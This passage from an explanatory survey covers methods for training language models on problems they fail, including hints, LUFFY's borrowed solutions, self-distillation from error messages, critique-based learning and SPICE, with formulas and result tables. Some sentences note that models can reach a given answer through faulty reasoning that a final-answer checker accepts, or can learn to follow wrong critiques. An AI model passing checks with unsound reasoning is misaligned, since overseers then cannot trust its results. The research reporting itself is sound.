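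For example, a hint that reveals a key number may lead to a solution that uses the number without deriving it. The model would be unlikely to write such a solution from the question alone. A hint to consider remainders after division by seven leaves the derivation to the model, which might have written the same solution without the hint. In the experiments, this reward kept dependence low and made the hints shorter and more conceptual.

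### Four kinds of help compared

An earlier method, guided self-improvement (GSI), shows that the most revealing hint is not always the best for training. Ding and colleagues developed it in 2024 to keep hard problems in a model's training data. The model first tries each problem eight times. If fewer than half of its answers are right, it tries again with one of four kinds of help: the correct answer, a full worked solution, a stronger model's comments on its mistake, or the opening steps of a solution, with more steps added after further failures. The model then trains on its correct solutions, paired with the original questions with the help removed.

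These results are for Llama-3-8B. Accuracy is averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on the original solutions alone gave 37.3%.

| Help on hard problems | Training problems with a correct solution | Samples drawn | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 240,000 | 36.9% |
| None, but up to 128 more samples | 88.7% | 1,260,000 | 37.6% |
| Correct answer | 98.5% | 310,000 | 38.7% |
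| Full worked solution | 99.8% | 290,000 | 39.1% |
| Stronger model's comments | 97.3% | 310,000 | 39.3% |
| Opening steps | 90.2% | 320,000 | 41.6% |

Opening steps gave the highest accuracy, although they solved the fewest training problems of the four. They also did best for two of the three other models and used about a quarter as many samples as the brute-force method.

One reason may be that the solutions are poor. When the prompt contains the answer, a model can reach it through faulty reasoning, and a checker that tests only the final answer will accept the solution. Ding and colleagues also found that models given a full solution tended to write fewer steps than it contained, sometimes leaving out essential ones. Training on such solutions may teach a model to skip steps even when it isn't given a solution.

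Ding and colleagues call their approach Socratic, after the practice of teaching by asking questions. Their stronger model, Llama-3-70B, was given the reference solution and the failed attempt, and it analysed and corrected the mistake. A guiding question would reveal less. For instance, if the weaker model had assumed that two numbers were both odd, the stronger model could ask whether their sum could then be 15. The weaker model would have to find the correction itself, so its new solution would be better evidence that it can do the step.

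### Mixing in another model's solutions

A borrowed solution can also enter training as one of the samples. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* with a method called LUFFY. "Off-policy" means that the text comes from something other than the model in training. For each problem, LUFFY draws seven samples from the model and adds one correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1. It then scores all eight and subtracts the average reward from each solution's reward.

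If the model's seven samples all fail, the average reward is 1/8. The borrowed solution then has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125, so the group produces an update where the model's samples alone would not. If six of the seven are right, the borrowed solution's advantage falls to +0.125, the same as for the model's own right answers. The borrowed solution therefore has less influence on training as the model improves.

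A difficulty remains with steps that the model finds improbable. In the basic version of the method, the largest possible push on a token with probability π is proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.01 at 1%. Training would mostly strengthen the parts of the borrowed solution that the model already tends to write. Yan and colleagues change the formula to

0.1 × π(1 − π) / (π + 0.1)²,

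which gives 0.07 at 50% and 0.08 at 1%. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the change increases the push only tenfold, from 0.000001 to 0.00001. Ordinary fine-tuning would push that token with a strength of almost 1, so LUFFY is better suited to uncommon steps than to ones the model almost never takes.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems and compared several ways of using the same source of solutions:

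| Training | Average of six mathematics tests | Average of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

The LUFFY paper emphasises gains of more than six points over earlier published models. The comparison with the paper's own reinforcement learning run is fairer, because both used the same data. In that comparison, LUFFY gained 4.6 points in mathematics and only half a point on the other tests, which covered science and general knowledge.

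Both methods that began with fine-tuning did much worse on the other tests. Yan and colleagues attribute this to rigid copying, which also made the models write answers that were too long. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on human solutions did even more harm. Those solutions differed greatly in style from the model's own reasoning, and fine-tuning disrupted that reasoning without replacing it with anything as effective.

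The clearest test on problems a model fails used Llama-3.1-8B. On a harder set of training problems, the reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY. LUFFY never put the borrowed solutions in the prompt, so the model did not come to depend on seeing them. The experiment tracked rewards only during training, so it does not show how well the model would do on new problems of the same difficulty.

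### Learning from error messages

For many tasks the environment already supplies useful text. A failed program may return the type of error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. A right-or-wrong reward discards all of this. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message as follows:

1. The model writes a program, and the tests return a message.
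2. The training software shows the message to the same model and recalculates the probability of each token in the original program.
3. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the message, towards the new ones.

In one example, the researchers asked a model for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that included n. After the feedback "Don't include n", the model gave a lower probability to the part of the code that added 1 to the upper limit. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. If the probability fell from 80% to 10%, the advantage would be ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. Other tokens could keep almost the same probability, so training would target the mistake and leave the rest of the program alone.

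The update doesn't require a correct program or a stronger model. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine very hard programming problems, each of which Qwen3-8B solved less than once in about 2,100 samples. They trained the model on one problem at a time, and it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases. Repeated sampling succeeded in 41.5%, and keeping the error messages in the model's prompt without training succeeded in 35.6%.

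The set is small, and the researchers left out problems that none of the three methods solved, so the percentages overstate how often any of the methods would succeed on problems this hard. One problem was solved only by training on the messages, after 321 attempts. A single message was rarely enough. At the start, the model still failed every time on 78% of the problems after reading the feedback, so the solutions came from many small corrections.

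The method depends on the model's ability to interpret a message. It did better than GRPO with larger Qwen models but worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

### Learning from critiques

A person or another model can explain mistakes that a program cannot describe. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Llama model answered a question, received a critique and answered again. Training then made the correct second answers more likely when the model was given only the original question.

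The method compares each second answer with the average reward of the first ones. If all the first answers are wrong and all the second ones right, each second answer has an advantage of 1. Comparing the second answers only with one another would give zero, and the model would learn nothing from a critique that always worked. In another version, the model also learns to predict the critique itself. These are its scores on a first attempt, with no critique:

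| Task | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Rewarding both answers | Learning from second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix, a grid puzzle | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

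The fourth column shows how a model can come to depend on help. Rewarding both answers let the model use critiques, but on three of the four tasks its first answers were no better than after ordinary training. Binary Matrix is a striking exception that Song and colleagues do not explain.

Critiques also corrected an error shared across questions. A model trained with rewards alone could get stuck declaring every problem infeasible, and critiques prompted it to try something else. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a bare statement of whether the answer was correct, learning from second answers worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. Much of that content may have come from the larger model's greater ability. The gains were also far smaller on mathematics than on puzzles, where the training and test problems were more alike.

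### Questions and answers from documents

The methods so far start from a fixed set of problems. A model can also write its own, but these may miss its weaknesses, as KataGo's self-play did, and their answers may be wrong. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces both risks by taking the material from documents. One model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As the Reasoner, it answers the question eight times without seeing the passage and earns a reward for each answer that matches the Challenger's.

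The document can contain facts the model has not learned, so the expected answer can differ from the one the model would give without the document. The Reasoner gets no reward for giving the same wrong answer eight times. The expected answer is still only as reliable as the document and the Challenger's reading of it.

Liu and colleagues trained four models on 20,000 documents. Average accuracy on mathematics and general reasoning tests rose from 35.8% to 44.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and by 5.7 to 11.9 points for the other three. All four scored higher than they did with R-Zero, a similar method in which the model invents questions without documents.

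The Challenger earns little reward for questions that the Reasoner always gets wrong. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a question earns the highest reward, 1, when half of the Reasoner's eight answers are right. It earns 0.37 if one answer is right and 0.04 if none is. This keeps most questions at a level where the Reasoner can learn, but it steers training away from the model's self-consistent errors. Those errors may still change if the Reasoner learns the missing facts from easier questions drawn from the same documents.

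A small set of human-labelled examples can provide a weaker guide. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a question-writing model receives a few of these examples before it writes new questions, which keeps it from drifting into odd or repetitive ones. The answering model trains on both the human-labelled and the new questions, with preference for those of medium difficulty. With no examples, the method becomes R-Zero. The human labels correct errors on the questions they cover, but the answers to the new questions need a separate check.

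### When the help is wrong

The harm from a faulty hint depends on what training rewards. If an opening contains a mistake, most continuations will probably reach a wrong answer and receive no reward, so the mistake mainly wastes samples. If a model imitates a full solution, it may learn the mistake directly. Yan and colleagues therefore discarded DeepSeek-R1 solutions with wrong final answers, but this filter keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

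Text feedback carries a similar risk. Song and colleagues check the second answer before training the model towards it, which limits the effect of a bad critique. Hübotter and colleagues' method trains the model towards whatever it gives a high probability after reading the feedback, so misleading feedback can change the model even when the correction is wrong. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained with critiques in the prompt may also learn to follow incorrect ones.

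### When nobody has a solution

Qu and colleagues could use human solutions because most training problems have them. Open research problems have no human solution yet, and the strongest models have no stronger model to copy. People can still write critiques, but Yang and colleagues note that experts may need a model's help to find errors in work at or beyond the limit of their expertise. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that even the correct opening steps of a solution may not be enough if the model lacks the knowledge to continue.

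Without a borrowed solution, a model can build on its own attempts. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, store partial attempts during training and use them as new starting points. The model tries to improve on each one and is sometimes prompted to take a substantially different approach. The method favours starting points where rewards vary most between samples. For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and zero if the model always fails. The method therefore needs some initial success or a score that gives partial credit.

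Related tasks can provide that initial success. Jiang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model could not learn a machine-learning task involving requests for free pizza when it trained on that task alone. It could when it also trained on two other tasks, detecting insults and identifying authors.

In Qu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding 256 easier problems lowered pass@16 on the hard ones from 32.9% to 23.8%, because training concentrated on problems the model could already solve. Rewarding more random token choices did not help either. When training included the openings of solutions to the hard problems, pass@16 on those problems was 38.9%, even with the easier problems in the mix.

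The choice of easier problems may explain the difference between the two studies. Qu and colleagues also trained a model on one hard problem together with one easy one. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an equally easy but unrelated one slowed it considerably.
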